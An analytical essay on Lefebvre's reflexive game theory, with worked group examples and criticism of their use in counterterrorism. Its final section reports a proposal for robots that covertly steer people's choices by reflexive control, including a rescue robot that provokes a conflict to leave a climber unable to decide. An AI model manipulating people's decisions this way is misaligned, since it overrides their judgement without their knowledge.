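# Vladimir Lefebvre's late reflexive game theory and its predictions of group decisions

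## From individual choice to group choice: Lefebvre's work before the 2010 lectures

Reflexive game theory is a mathematical method for predicting what each member of a group will choose, based on the alliances and conflicts within the group and on what each member presses the others to do. Vladimir Lefebvre (1936–2020), a Soviet-born mathematical psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, set it out in lectures published in Russian in 2009 and in English in 2010. By then he had been working on the underlying problem for more than forty years. Classical game theory looks for the best choice a player can make, given what the other players may do. In *Sketch of Reflexive Game Theory*, Lefebvre (1998) aimed to predict "real choices rather than the optimal decision making".

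Semenov (2017) recounts Lefebvre's career in *Полифоническая персонология В.А. Лефевра и фундаментальное развитие рефлексивных наук о человеке*. Lefebvre lived through the siege of Leningrad as a child, moved to Moscow, and in 1963 completed a degree in physics and mathematics at Moscow State University, studying by correspondence while he worked. He did research on military cybernetics for the Soviet defence establishment, published on the logic of reflexive games in 1965, and in 1971 defended the country's first dissertation on reflexion in engineering psychology. He emigrated to the United States in 1974. Semenov, an admirer who spoke at Lefebvre's Moscow seminar as a young man, adds that the Soviet work made it possible, in simulated conflicts, to outplay an opponent who followed classical game theory, but he gives no figures. In America Lefebvre became known for *Algebra of Conscience*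 (1982), which held that the West and the Soviet Union lived by fundamentally different ethical systems (Umpleby, *Vladimir Lefebvre's Theory of Two Systems of Ethical Cognition*).

### Reflexion and reflexive control

Lefebvre uses "reflexion" to mean forming images of oneself and of others. My image of you may contain your image of me. For example, a father wants his daughter to wear a coat. He knows that she thinks he fusses and that she will refuse whatever he urges, so he remarks that the coat is probably too grown-up for her, and she puts it on. His image of her, which includes her image of him, is reflexion. His remark is reflexive control, which means influencing someone so that they themselves choose what the influencer wants. Mikhaleva (2019), in *Моделирование рефлексивного взаимодействия сторон в условиях конфликта интересов*, defines it similarly, as an influence that inclines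 people toward a decision the controlling side has prepared.

In *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion*, two other Russian theorists, Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014), start from the more basic premise that people's mental image of reality never quite matches reality itself.

The idea entered Soviet psychology partly through laboratory games. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber, in *Functions of Fast Reflexion in Bipolar Choice*, describe experiments from the 1960s in which people played against a computer program. The program first taught them a winning strategy, then changed its tactics so that the strategy began to lose. People dropped the strategy abruptly rather than gradually, and often they "suddenly" understood that the opponent had been misleading them from the start. This was hard to describe because words such as "realization" and "intention" change their meaning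 with the context, and psychologists had spent decades trying to get rid of them. Lefebvre's solution was to represent a person as a mathematical function and look for the person's self-image as a smaller function inside it.

Lefebvre and Adams-Webber also came to think that much reflexion is unconscious. They hypothesized that people in every culture are born with a mechanism that automatically builds images of the self and others, and that no one can switch it off, just as no one can stop understanding their native language. They said it works in one or two milliseconds, which is hard to believe for a computation of this kind because a single nerve impulse lasts about that long. The formula does not depend on that figure.

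### A formula for one person's choice

Lefebvre presented the *Sketch* at a workshop in Los Alamos in August 1998, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published it. The individual model behind it has one subject and two options, a positive pole and a negative pole. Which option counts as positive depends on the subject's own values. Suppose that someone finds a wallet and thinks it right to return it. Returning it is then the positive pole and keeping it the negative one. Four quantities describe the situation, each between 0 and 1:

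- x1 is the pressure of the world toward the positive option at the moment of choice.
- x2 is the pressure toward the positive option that the subject expects from past experience.
- x3 is the subject's intention, the probability with which they plan to choose the positive option.
- X1 is the subject's readiness, the probability with which they are actually prepared to choose it.

The model ties them together in one equation:

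X1 = x1 + (1 − x1)(1 − x2)x3

Lefebvre (1995), in *Human Choice*, derived this formula from a principle rather than by fitting a curve to data. An experiment might show that a coefficient is almost certainly smaller than 0.001, but it cannot show that the coefficient is exactly zero, as the structure of the formula requires. He followed the example of the anthropic principle in cosmology, which rules out any model of the universe in which observers could not exist. Under his own "Principle of Freedom", people have free will and, under certain circumstances, also freedom of choice. To separate the two, he imagined a subject who picks an option by casting a die, and who may first select the die from an endless stock, each weighted differently. Free will means that the subject can plan to use any die, whatever the state of the world. Freedom of choice means that the state of the world at least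 sometimes allows them to use the die they planned on.

Lefebvre first postulates that X1 is linear in each of the three variables when the other two are fixed. He then uses three axioms to determine the rest of the function.

1. If x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, then X1 = x3. The world pushes toward the bad option and the subject knows it, so the choice is the subject's own, and so is the responsibility.
2. If x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, then X1 = 0. The world pushes toward the bad option while the subject believes that it always pushes toward the good one. The subject gives way.
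3. If x1 = 1, then X1 = 1. Temptation comes only from outside, so when the world urges the good option, the subject takes it.

When x1 is 0, readiness must change linearly from x3 at x2 = 0 (the first axiom) to 0 at x2 = 1 (the second), so it equals (1 − x2)x3. As x1 goes from 0 to 1, readiness must change linearly from (1 − x2)x3 to 1 (the third axiom), which gives the formula.

The axioms are strongly moral in tone, and Karl Popper, in a note on Lefebvre's 1992 book, warned that no psychologist would like them because they seem to make man "an essentially moral being". Lefebvre answered that he used moral philosophy only as a technique for finding initial conditions. Bulitko (2002), in *On Successive Approximations To The Choice Problem and Logic*, reports that the formula also follows from a model of a creature that keeps correcting its own preferences against its surroundings. Lefebvre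 (2004), in *Bipolarity, Choice, and Entro-Field*, called the existing models of two-option choice "phenomenological", unconnected with the way living things process information, and derived the model again from a general definition of a self-reflexive system and a single added axiom. These other derivations give Lefebvre's answer some support because they make the moral reading optional, but they are not evidence that people obey the formula.

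Back to the wallet. The street is empty, so the pressure to return it is weak: x1 = 0.3. The finder's experience of such moments is mixed: x2 = 0.5. The intention is good: x3 = 0.8. Then

X1 = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58.

The finder meant to return the wallet with probability 0.8 and is ready to do so with probability 0.58. Oddly, readiness falls as the pressure toward honesty that the finder expects (x2) rises. If the finder had expected no such pressure (x2 = 0), readiness would be 0.86. If they had expected the world always to push toward honesty (x2 = 1), it would be 0.3 and the good intention would have no effect.

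Lefebvre explains this with the self-image. The formula applies one simpler function, F(x, y) = 1 − y + xy, twice, so that X1 = F(x1, F(x2, x3)). He proved that no other function works in both places. The inner part, X2 = F(x2, x3), is the subject's image of the self. In the wallet example, X2 = 1 − 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the outer function then gives 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58 again.

Lefebvre and Adams-Webber read the inner part as a kind of conscience. In their example, the subject intends to do good and expects the world to encourage it (x2 = 1, x3 = 1), so he sees himself as good (X2 = 1). But the world presses toward evil (x1 = 0), and he does the bad thing. Next time he expects that pressure (x2 = 0). With the same intention, he now sees himself as about to do wrong (X2 = 0), feels a prick of conscience, and does the good thing (X1 = 1). The theorem covers only the splitting of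 the function, and calling the inner part a self-image is an interpretation. Oddly, this interpretation implies that a stronger intention to do good gives the subject a worse image of himself unless x2 is 1.

Intentions can't be observed from outside, which makes them hard to use in prediction. Lefebvre therefore assumes a "Realist", a subject who plans only what he can carry out, so that x3 = X1. The variable x3 also represents the subject's model of himself within his self-image. Lefebvre (2002) treated the match between the subject and this second-order image as a general tendency of behaviour in both animals and people. Substituting X1 for x3 removes intention from the formula, which becomes X1 = x1/(x1 + x2 − x1x2). A Realist who finds the wallet under the same pressures returns it with probability 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. If x1 and x2 are both 0, any value of X1 satisfies the equation,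 so the subject is free to choose and the model makes no prediction.

This rests on Lefebvre's more general scheme, in which the forecaster writes an equation for the subject's choice and looks at its solutions. If there is exactly one, the forecast is exact. If there are several, the subject has some freedom, and the forecaster can only say what the subject will not do. If there are none, the subject refuses to choose. This last case never arises in the two-option formula, but it does in the later group theory, where Lefebvre interprets it as being unable to decide.

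### The lectures and the move to groups

Lefebvre and Adams-Webber call the individual model the simplest possible model of its kind, one in which the subject has an image of himself but not of anyone else. The model combines whatever friends, rivals or superiors want from him into a single number, the pressure of the world, without identifying who wants what.

The lectures bring other people back into the model. *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory* (2010) cites the lectures in a Russian edition (Cogito-Center, Moscow, 2009) and an English one (Leaf & Oaks, Los Angeles, 2010). Its reference list also includes Lefebvre's chapter "Reflexive analysis of groups", from a 2009 Springer volume on computational models for counterterrorism, so the group theory reached English readers in a security context before the English edition did. According to Semenov, the theory aims to predict the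 choice of an individual in a group and to study how far reflexive control can steer that choice. The lectures work through cases from personal relations, ethics, law, politics and war.

*Modeling multistage decision processes with Reflexive Game Theory* (2012), a later exposition, lists two new things the forecaster must know. One is the structure of the group, meaning whether each pair of subjects is in alliance or in conflict. The other is the influences the subjects exert on each other. A table showing who presses whom toward what thus replaces the single number x1. Tarasenko (2015), in *Socializing Autonomous Units with the Reflexive Game Theory and Resonate-and-Fire neurons*, also counts autonomous agents as subjects.

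The subject now also chooses an alternative, which is a set of elementary actions, whereas the earlier model gave a probability of choosing the positive pole. Suppose that a university department can hire a lecturer, buy a microscope, do both or do neither. These two actions give four alternatives: {hire}, {buy}, the full set {hire, buy}, written as 1, and the empty set, written as 0, which means doing nothing. Three actions would give eight alternatives. The sets obey Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", so the forecast is a list of the alternatives open to the subject, without probabilities. This forecast is easy to refute if it lists only one alternative, but impossible to refute if it lists them all.

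The group method is closer to the earlier individual model than it looks. If x and y can only be 0 or 1, the individual model's function F(x, y) = 1 − y + xy is the Boolean expression "x or not y", which is the operation the group method uses to combine its terms.

The main substantive addition is the assumption that group members pursuing their personal interests may not harm the group as a whole. Semenov calls this the "ban on egoism"; in English it is known as the anti-selfishness principle. The published description of the English edition, Lefebvre (2010), *Lectures on the Reflexive Games Theory*, states it in almost the same words as Semenov, and both texts describe it as being as fundamental to reflexive game theory as the principle of guaranteed result is to the classical theory.

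Under the principle of guaranteed result, a player chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. If one action may bring a gain of 5 or a loss of 2, and another a gain of 1 or 2, the player takes the second because it guarantees at least 1. This principle and the anti-selfishness principle may well hold the same place in their respective theories, but they are open to different kinds of objection. Guaranteed result is advice, so a player who ignores it has perhaps played badly but hasn't shown the advice to be wrong. The anti-selfishness principle belongs to a theory meant to predict real choices, and people do sometimes embezzle from their firms or wreck their parties for personal gain. "May not" can mean that a member is forbidden to harm the group or that a member will not do it, and the Russian verb in Semenov's version, "не может", is just as ambiguous. The principle is a prediction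 only on the second reading, and on that reading every embezzler is evidence against it.

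## How the method computes each member's choice

The university department is considering two actions, hiring a lecturer (α) and buying a microscope (β), so its four alternatives are {α}, {β}, 1 = {α, β} and 0. The head of department (a) and two professors (b and c) have a say. The head is allied with both professors, who are in conflict with each other. In *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory*, Tarasenko works through the same relations, and the pressures given below, using only letters.

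The calculation uses three operations on alternatives. The product xy contains the actions in both x and y, the sum x + y contains those in at least one of them, and not-x contains those not in x. So {α}{β} = 0, {α} + {β} = 1 and not-{α} = {β}.

### From the graph to the polynomial

The forecaster draws the relationship graph and rewrites it as a polynomial, an expression with one letter for each subject. An alliance becomes multiplication and a conflict becomes addition. The conflict between the professors, b and c, gives b + c, and the alliance of the head, a, with both gives a(b + c).

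Tarasenko (2011), in *Emotionally Colorful Reflexive Games*, explains why. Two allies can compromise, so their joint influence is whatever they both want, but two opponents never compromise, so their joint influence includes everything that either wants. An awkward result is that if one ally wants {α} and the other wants {β}, their joint influence is 0, which is pressure to do nothing, while two opponents with the same wishes jointly press for both actions.

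Lefebvre had not always treated this assignment as universal. His earlier algebra of moral judgement, which Tsvetkova (2015) describes in *Рефлексивное моделирование взаимодействия субъектов политики*, has two ethical systems. The first treats compromise as multiplication and confrontation as addition, as the group theory does, and the second swaps the two operations. Lefebvre held that whole societies live by one system or the other, so one would expect the group method to need a second version, but Tarasenko's expositions use only the first system.

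The forecaster also fills in the influence matrix. Each row shows what one subject presses on the others:

| | on a | on b | on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a presses | – | {α} | {β} |
| b presses | {β} | – | {β} |
| c presses | {β} | {β} | – |

Everyone presses for the microscope, except that the head urges b to hire a lecturer.

### The diagonal form and folding

The polynomial describes the group. To get from it to a person's choice, Lefebvre breaks the polynomial into its parts and writes them above it as an exponent. Here a(b + c) is the product of a and b + c, and b + c is the sum of b and c, which leaves only single letters. On one line, with ^ for "to the power of", the diagonal form is

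[a(b + c)]^([a] · [b + c]^([b] + [c]))

Tarasenko reads the whole expression as the subject, the exponent as the subject's image of himself, and an exponent within that exponent as an image held by that self-image.

Folding turns this tower into an ordinary Boolean expression by the rule

P^W = P + not-W

The forecaster starts at the top:

1. [b + c]^([b] + [c]) = (b + c) + not-(b + c) = 1, because every action is either in a set or missing from it.
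2. The exponent of the whole polynomial is therefore a · 1 = a.
3. The whole form folds to a(b + c) + not-a.

All three subjects get this same expression. Their forecasts differ only because each has a different unknown and comes under different pressures.

### The decision equation

The decision equation sets the subject's own letter equal to the folded expression. For the head it is a = a(b + c) + not-a, and for the professors the left side is b or c. The subject's letter appears on both sides, standing for the choice on the left and the intention on the right. Mikhaleva (2019), citing Lefebvre's lectures, explains that the two coincide for a "purposeful" subject, one who can carry out what he intends. This is the same "Realist" assumption as in the individual model. If the subject is not purposeful, the forecaster puts the known intention on the right side and evaluates that side to get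 the choice.

To solve the equation, the forecaster rewrites it in canonical form:

x = Ax + B(not-x)

A is the folded expression with x set to 1, and B is the same expression with x set to 0. Both depend only on the other subjects' influences.

The equation is easiest to follow one action at a time, because Boolean operations treat each action separately:

- If an action is in both A and B, the subject takes it.
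- If it is in A but not in B, the equation holds either way, and the subject is free to take it or leave it.
- If it is in neither, the subject leaves it.
- If it is in B but not in A, the subject must take the action exactly when he does not take it, which is impossible.

A solution therefore exists only if B ⊆ A, meaning that every action in B is also in A. The subject may then choose any x with B ⊆ x ⊆ A. If B is not contained in A, the subject is in frustration and cannot decide.

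For the head, A = b + c and B = 1. Both professors press the head to choose {β}, so A = {β}. Hiring is in B but not in A, so the head is frustrated.

For professor b, A = 1 and B = c + not-a. The head, a, presses {α} on b, so not-a = {β}. Since c presses {β} on b, B = {β} + {β} = {β}. Professor b therefore chooses {β} or {α, β}.

For professor c, A = 1 and B = b + not-a. The other two members, a and b, both press c to choose {β}, so b = {β}, not-a = {α}, and B = {β} + {α} = {α, β} = 1. Since A and B both equal 1, professor c chooses {α, β}.

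These forecasts are strange. The head cannot decide even though both professors want the same thing. If one had pressed {α} and the other {β}, A would have been 1 and the head would have done both. Because B is always 1 for the head, he takes every action if the professors' wishes together cover all the actions, and is frustrated otherwise. The forecast for professor c is even stranger. Both colleagues urge c to buy only the microscope, yet c must also hire a lecturer. Because the head does not press c to hire, the term not-a adds hiring to c's choice.

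### Why the exponent adds what is missing

The folding rule comes from Lefebvre's moral algebra, where 1 meant good and 0 meant evil. Tsvetkova explains that the base stands for an act and the exponent for the subject's assessment of it. The rule gives 1^1 = 1, 1^0 = 1, 0^1 = 0 and 0^0 = 1, so the result is evil only when someone does wrong and thinks well of himself. The value of 0^0 expresses an axiom that evil which has recognised itself as evil is good. Tarasenko notes that the operation is equivalent to logical implication, "if W, then P".

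Applied to sets of actions, the rule leaves out an action only if the self-image contains it and the polynomial does not, so every action missing from the self-image is included. This makes some sense when the missing thing is goodness and the subject feels a pang of conscience, but it is much harder to see why a professor should hire a lecturer because hiring is missing from his self-image. Tarasenko takes the rule from *Algebra of Conscience* without giving a new argument for applying it to actions.

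The same operation produces the Boolean version of the 1998 formula. With x1 for the pressure of the world, x2 for the expected pressure and x3 for the intention,

x1^(x2^x3) = x1 + not-(x2 + not-x3) = x1 + (not-x2)x3

When the variables are all 0 or 1, this equals x1 + (1 − x1)(1 − x2)x3. For a Realist, x3 is the choice x, so A = x1 + not-x2 and B = x1. B is always contained in A, so the individual model never produces frustration.

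Both models use the same operation, but the individual tower has a different psychological quantity on each level, while the group tower repeats the parts of one polynomial. Evidence for the individual formula would therefore not support putting a group's polynomial in the tower.

### The other mixed group of three

Now suppose that the head falls out with professor c. The head and b are still allied, and both are in conflict with c. The polynomial is ab + c and its diagonal form is

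[ab + c]^([ab]^([a][b]) + [c])

At the top, [ab]^([a][b]) = ab + not-(ab) = 1. The exponent is then 1 + c = 1, so the whole form folds to ab + c + not-1. Since not-1 is 0, this equals ab + c, the same expression as before folding.

Setting each subject's letter to 1 and then to 0 gives the bounds:

- c ⊆ a ⊆ b + c
- c ⊆ b ⊆ a + c
- ab ⊆ c ⊆ 1

The lower bound is always contained in the upper one, so nobody in this group can be frustrated. Under the same influence matrix as before, the quarrel changes the forecasts for the head and for c:

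| Subject | a allied with both, a(b + c) | a in conflict with c, ab + c |
|---|---|---|
| a | frustrated | {β} |
| b | {β} or {α, β} | {β} or {α, β} |
| c | {α, β} | {β} or {α, β} |

The two groups are easy to confuse. Tarasenko's 2015 paper on autonomous units describes the first group but gives it the polynomial ab + c, then uses the equations for a(b + c) in the worked example. The paper reports that a is frustrated, but ab + c predicts {β} for a.

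*Modeling multistage decision processes with Reflexive Game Theory* gives a larger example, in which allies can cancel one another out. A company director, c, is in conflict with three advisers, a, b and d, who are allied with one another. They are discussing an aggressive (α), a moderate (β) and a soft (γ) marketing strategy. Advisers a and b press for the aggressive strategy, d for the soft one, and the director for the moderate one. The polynomial abd + c again folds to itself.

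For adviser a, the upper bound is bd + c = {α}{γ} + {β} = {β}, and the lower bound is c = {β}, so a supports the moderate strategy. Adviser b does too. Advisers a and b want the same thing, but d wants something different, which reduces the allies' joint pressure on a and on b to nothing and leaves only the director's. Adviser d may choose {β} or {α, β}. The director's bounds are abd = 0 and 1, so the method does not rule out any choice by the director.

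### Groups that always choose everything

If all members of a group are allied with one another, the polynomial P is the product of all the letters. Its parts are the single letters, and multiplying them gives P. The diagonal form is therefore P^P, which folds to P + not-P = 1. If all members are in conflict with one another, the polynomial is a sum and its parts add up to the same sum, so the result is also 1. In both cases, every member's decision equation is x = 1, regardless of how the members influence one another. This includes every group of two, since two people have only one relation.

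Lefebvre stated this result as a lemma and called such groups "super-active" because each member chooses the set of all actions. In *The Inverse Task*, Tarasenko concludes that nobody can influence the members of a super-active group by urging alternatives on them, and that the only way to make the group controllable is to change the relations among its members. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of reflexive control. For example, a father who wants his daughter to wear a coat forms a two-person group with her. If wearing the coat is the only action under discussion, the method predicts that she will put it on regardless of what he says.

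The form can also fold to 1 when relations are mixed. Suppose that b and c are allied, both are in conflict with d, and a is allied with all three. The polynomial is a(bc + d). Its inner part, bc + d, has the same structure as ab + c and folds to itself, so the exponent of the whole is also a(bc + d), and the form folds to 1.

If the department can afford both the lecturer and the microscope, choosing 1 means getting both. When the actions are incompatible, explanations of 1 vary. In one of Tarasenko's examples, two children may climb a tree or play with a ball, and {α, β} means that a child is hesitating. In the marketing example, Tarasenko interprets {α, β} as "aggressive or moderate" and also suggests that it would let each adviser manage a separate part of the company. If 1 means hesitation, an observer could hardly distinguish it from frustration, which is a different outcome in the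 algebra. A test would therefore have to fix the meaning of 1 before anyone looked at what the group did.

Mikhaleva leaves out folding and puts the polynomial directly into the decision equation, which can change the prediction greatly. In one of her examples, five people have three possible actions. S1 and S2 are rivals, as are S3 and S4. Each member of one pair is allied with both members of the other, and S5 is in conflict with all four. She finds that S1 may choose {α2} or {α2, α3}. But the polynomial, (S1 + S2)(S3 + S4) + S5, folds to 1, so the full method predicts that all five people take all three actions. Mikhaleva also reports Lefebvre's result about super-active groups, which is false without folding. For two allies, the unfolded equation is a = ab, so a can choose anything from 0 up to whatever b presses a to choose.

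### Groups that have no polynomial

To write a polynomial, the forecaster must divide the group into two parts so that every relation between the parts is of the same kind, and then divide each part in the same way until only individuals remain. This is always possible with three people, but not always with four. Suppose that a is allied with b, b with c, and c with d, and that every other pair is in conflict. If the forecaster separates a from the rest, one relation between the two parts is an alliance and two are conflicts. Separating a and b from c and d also leaves both alliances and conflicts between the parts, as does every other division.

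According to *The Inverse Task*, a graph can be written as a polynomial unless it contains a certain pattern of four subjects, which this chain does. The mathematics comes from a 1982 paper by William Batchelder and Lefebvre, *A Mathematical Analysis of a Natural Class of Partitions of a Graph*, which Tarasenko cites for the one-to-one correspondence between graphs without this pattern and polynomials. Because of this correspondence, each polynomial breaks up in only one way, so two forecasters who agree on the graph cannot arrive at different diagonal forms.

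Graph theorists call the same family cographs. Here a line between two points means an alliance, and no line means a conflict. A cograph is a graph in which no four points form a chain like the one above. Equivalently, one can build a cograph from single points by repeatedly putting two graphs side by side (Lefebvre's addition) or joining every point of one to every point of the other (his multiplication).

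The restriction rules out few patterns in small groups but most patterns in larger ones. Four people can have 64 patterns of alliance and conflict, and 52 of them have a polynomial. For five people the figure is 472 out of 1,024, and for six it is 5,504 out of 32,768, or about one in six. Real alliances are not random, and a group that splits into two solid camps always has a polynomial. Still, a forecaster dealing with six or more parties will probably encounter patterns that don't have one.

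When a group's graph has no polynomial, Lefebvre's remedy is to remove members other than the subject whose choice is being predicted. The forecaster removes them one at a time, beginning with those who matter least to the subject, until the remaining graph has a polynomial. The algebra gives no measure of importance, so the forecaster has to judge who matters least, and that judgement can change the forecast. In the chain, b is allied with a and c and in conflict with d. If the forecaster drops d, b is left with two allies who are in conflict with each other, the position in which the head of department was frustrated. If the forecaster drops a or c instead, b can't be frustrated under any pressures.

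Some people have no effect even when they remain in the group. *The Inverse Task* considers a group in which b is allied with a and d, who are in conflict with each other, while c is in conflict with all three. The group's polynomial, b(a + d) + c, folds to b + c. What a and d want therefore makes no difference to anyone's choice, including their own, and a and d each choose everything that b and c urge on them.

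### The anti-selfishness principle in the algebra

Tarasenko describes the whole theory as based on the anti-selfishness principle, but the principle is hard to find in the calculation. The matrix records what people want from one another, but nothing records who gains or loses from an action. Neither Tarasenko nor Mikhaleva uses the principle to justify any step, including multiplication for alliances, the folding rule, and the condition B ⊆ A.

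The calculation arguably reflects the spirit of the principle that members must do the group no harm, but does not enforce it. Everyone's choice comes from a single expression for the whole group, and a purposeful subject can follow his own wishes only within the bounds set by other people's influences. A choice within those bounds can still harm the group. For example, if α is hiring a lecturer, β is embezzling the department's money, and all the members are allied, the expression folds to 1. Each member then chooses {α, β} and embezzles, even if all the others press only for the lecturer. To keep the forecast in line with the principle, the forecaster would have to remove embezzlement from the list of actions before the calculation.

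## Applications to terrorism, political conflict and robots

### Counterterrorism

Lefebvre's chapter "Reflexive Analysis of Groups" fills 38 pages of *Computational Methods for Counterterrorism* (2009), edited by Argamon and Newton Howard. In its description of the book, the publisher promises software that analysts can use to predict the effects of real conflicts, and stresses that terrorist networks have "fluid, non-hierarchical structures". The group method can handle the lack of hierarchy because a relationship graph has no ranks. Fluidity is a bigger problem, since a single quarrel can change the forecast for several members at once.

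On 20 February 2010, Lefebvre spoke at a symposium on mathematical technologies for counterterrorism and border security, part of a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in San Diego. The abstract published by AAAS (2010) lists the method's inputs and outputs but does not name a terrorist group or give a matrix or forecast. It also states the anti-selfishness principle as a rule that a subject "must not" damage the group, which sounds more like a prohibition than a prediction. In *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory*, Tarasenko cites the 2009 chapter for the claim that the theory can predict terrorists' behaviour, but gives no example.

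An invented case shows how hard the method would be to use here. Two allied members of a cell, a and b, are in conflict with the police, c. The possible actions are attacking (α) and surrendering (β). The polynomial is ab + c, so the bounds on a's choice are c ⊆ a ⊆ b + c. The police press for surrender, and the two members urge each other to attack. The method predicts that both members surrender, with or without an attack, simply because the police want them to. If the analyst leaves the police out, the two members form a super-active group, and each both attacks and surrenders.

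The analyst could instead enter what police conduct actually drives the members to do. If raids provoke attacks, the police entry becomes {α}, and the method predicts that both members attack. This prediction is more believable, but it repeats the analyst's own judgement that raids provoke attacks.

### Torture and the two ethical systems

Lefebvre also wrote "The Torturer's Dilemma", a paper on torturing terrorist suspects, with the mathematician Jonathan Farley. Farley presented its argument to newspaper readers in *Math shows long-term consequences of condoning torture*, when he was a science fellow at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The article appeared in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, according to the blog post *The Mathematics of Social Ethics* (2006).

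The full text, CISAC's *The Torturer's Dilemma*, starts from Lefebvre's two ethical systems. People in one system accept evil means to a good end, and people in the other reject them. Lefebvre assumed, among other things, that society thinks more highly of people who judge their own acts correctly. He derived that people in a society that accepts compromising good with evil will more often seek confrontation with one another. Farley concludes that if Americans came to accept torture, their society might become one of individuals in conflict. He compares the two societies to two roads. Drivers gain respect by giving way on the first road but lose face by doing so on the second, so traffic on the second moves more slowly.

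Farley's evidence is a survey from the 1970s in which Soviet émigrés overwhelmingly said that a doctor should hide a cancer diagnosis to spare the patient suffering, while Americans overwhelmingly disagreed. This may show that the two populations differed, but it doesn't show that a population would become more quarrelsome if it changed its mind about torture. Lying to a patient out of kindness is also very different from torturing a prisoner. Farley concedes that one cannot experiment with societies or predict the future.

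His argument has no relationship graph, influence matrix or list of actions, so it is not evidence for or against the group method. The same is true of his report that the U.S. State Department used Lefebvre's insights during the 1986 Reykjavik negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, more than twenty years before the lectures.

Tsvetkova applies the ethical systems to political actors in general. She describes politics as a struggle to have one's own values accepted as everyone's, and argues that an actor's ethical system shapes how that actor treats opponents. An actor of the first system in conflict with a partner tends to seek compromise, because compromise raises the ethical status of his self-image. An actor of the second system tends to keep the conflict going, because ending it would lower that status. This is the same idea as Farley's two roads. This approach predicts a tendency toward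 compromise or confrontation, whereas the group method gives a list of alternatives that one person may choose in one situation.

### Degrees of alliance

Mikhaleva does use the group method, but without the folding step. The graph treats each pair of people as either allies or opponents, while real relations come in degrees. She therefore gives each pair a number from 0 (confrontation) to 1 (an alliance of complete trust) and sets a threshold. Pairs at or above it count as allies, and the rest as opponents.

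In her five-person example, S1 and S2 remain rivals when the threshold is lowered, as do S3 and S4, but S5 changes from everyone's opponent to everyone's ally. By her calculation, S4 could previously choose {α1, α2} or all three actions, but can now only do nothing. S1 could previously choose {α2} or {α2, α3}, and can now choose {α2} or do nothing.

Folding gives a very different result. The polynomial for the new graph, (S1 + S2)(S3 + S4)S5, folds to (S1 + S2)(S3 + S4) + not-S5. With the same influence matrix, S1 must choose {α1, α3} or all three actions, and S5 is frustrated, whereas in Mikhaleva's version S5 may choose {α3} or nothing. Two forecasters using the same graph and matrix could therefore make forecasts for S1 that have no alternative in common. Only a comparison with real choices could show which forecast, if either, is right.

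Setting the threshold is also a problem for prediction. Mikhaleva writes that people's choices, and how well the results serve their goals, indicate the true threshold, but a forecaster who sets it this way must already know the choices and so isn't predicting them.

Recent applications of Lefebvre's group method are hard to find, partly because other theorists now use the name "reflexive games". The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists a 2003 work by Novikov and Chkhartishvili as "the first exposition of reflexive games", although Lefebvre had published on the logic of reflexive games in 1965. Their theory is a different one, based on what players believe about the situation and about one another's beliefs.

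### The inverse task

In the forecasts so far, a choice is calculated from known pressures. In 2010 Tarasenko reversed this calculation and called the result the inverse task. It expresses reflexive control as a system of equations, which the controller solves to find the pressures that will make one subject choose as the controller wants.

Take the group ab + c again, in which a and b are allied and both are in conflict with c. The controller wants a to choose {α} and nothing else. Since c ⊆ a ⊆ b + c, this requires both bounds to equal {α}:

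- c = {α}
- b + c = {α}

So c must press {α}, and b must press either {α} or nothing. With two actions, b and c can each press any of four alternatives, so only two of the sixteen combinations work.

Only two of the sixteen combinations work. Six pass the check of putting {α} into the decision equation and seeing whether the equation holds, but four of those six also allow a choice the controller does not want. For example, if b presses {α} and c presses nothing, both {α} and doing nothing are solutions, and a is free to take either.

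To handle larger groups, Tarasenko proves one lemma for sums and one for products. If b + c must equal some target, b and c must together cover the target and include nothing outside it. If bc must equal the target, b and c must each include all of it and have nothing else in common. The controller can use these two rules to break down any influence equation one operation at a time.

The solution often depends on people the controller does not control. If c wants a to choose {α}, c can press for {α}, but b may press for {β}, and a may then choose both actions. Some choices also cannot be induced by any pressure. In a(b + c), the group of the head of department and the two professors, the head either takes every action or is frustrated, so no pressures will get him to choose the microscope alone. If every choice the subject could make is unacceptable, Tarasenko advises putting the subject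 into frustration.

### Robots that persuade people

Tarasenko developed the inverse task mainly for groups of people and robots. He wants robots to persuade people not to take risks, without using physical force. He believes persuasion is more effective because people treat the resulting decision as their own.

His robot has three modules. One works out the robot's own choice from the pressures on it, as the theory does for any other subject. Another predicts what each person will choose and solves the inverse task for that person. The third filters out dangerous alternatives, based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. If this module removes every choice predicted for the robot, the robot ignores the prediction and takes an approved alternative.

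In the first example, two children, a and c, have robot babysitters, b and d respectively. Each child is allied with his own robot, and all other pairs are in conflict. The children can compete at climbing a tall tree (α) or play with a ball (β). The polynomial ab + cd folds to itself, so the bounds on the first child's choice are cd ⊆ a ⊆ b + cd. If both robots urge him to play ball, the upper bound is {β}, whatever the other child urges, so he plays ball or, in some cases, does nothing. If both robots urge him to do nothing, he rests.

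This control is complete only while the child and the robot are allies. The child may well stop regarding his robot babysitter as an ally after being told not to climb a tree. The polynomial then becomes a + b + cd, which also folds to itself, and the child may choose {β} or {α, β}. The same advice from the same two robots can no longer keep him out of the tree.

The second example has two climbers and a rescue robot. Climber b has fallen into a crevasse, unhurt but unable to get out. Climber a can attempt the rescue himself (α), which is dangerous, or leave it to the robot (β). All three are allied at first, so the group is super-active and nobody can influence anyone. The robot, c, therefore starts a conflict with b, for instance by not responding to his orders. The polynomial becomes a(b + c), and a is now in the same position as the head of department. The robot cannot get him to choose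 {β}, so it tries to leave him unable to decide. The table shows what happens to a under each combination of pressures.

| | robot presses nothing | robot presses {α} | robot presses {β} | robot presses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b presses nothing | frustrated | frustrated | frustrated | {α, β} |
| b presses {α} | frustrated | frustrated | {α, β} | {α, β} |
| b presses {β} | frustrated | {α, β} | frustrated | {α, β} |
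| b presses both | {α, β} | {α, β} | {α, β} | {α, β} |

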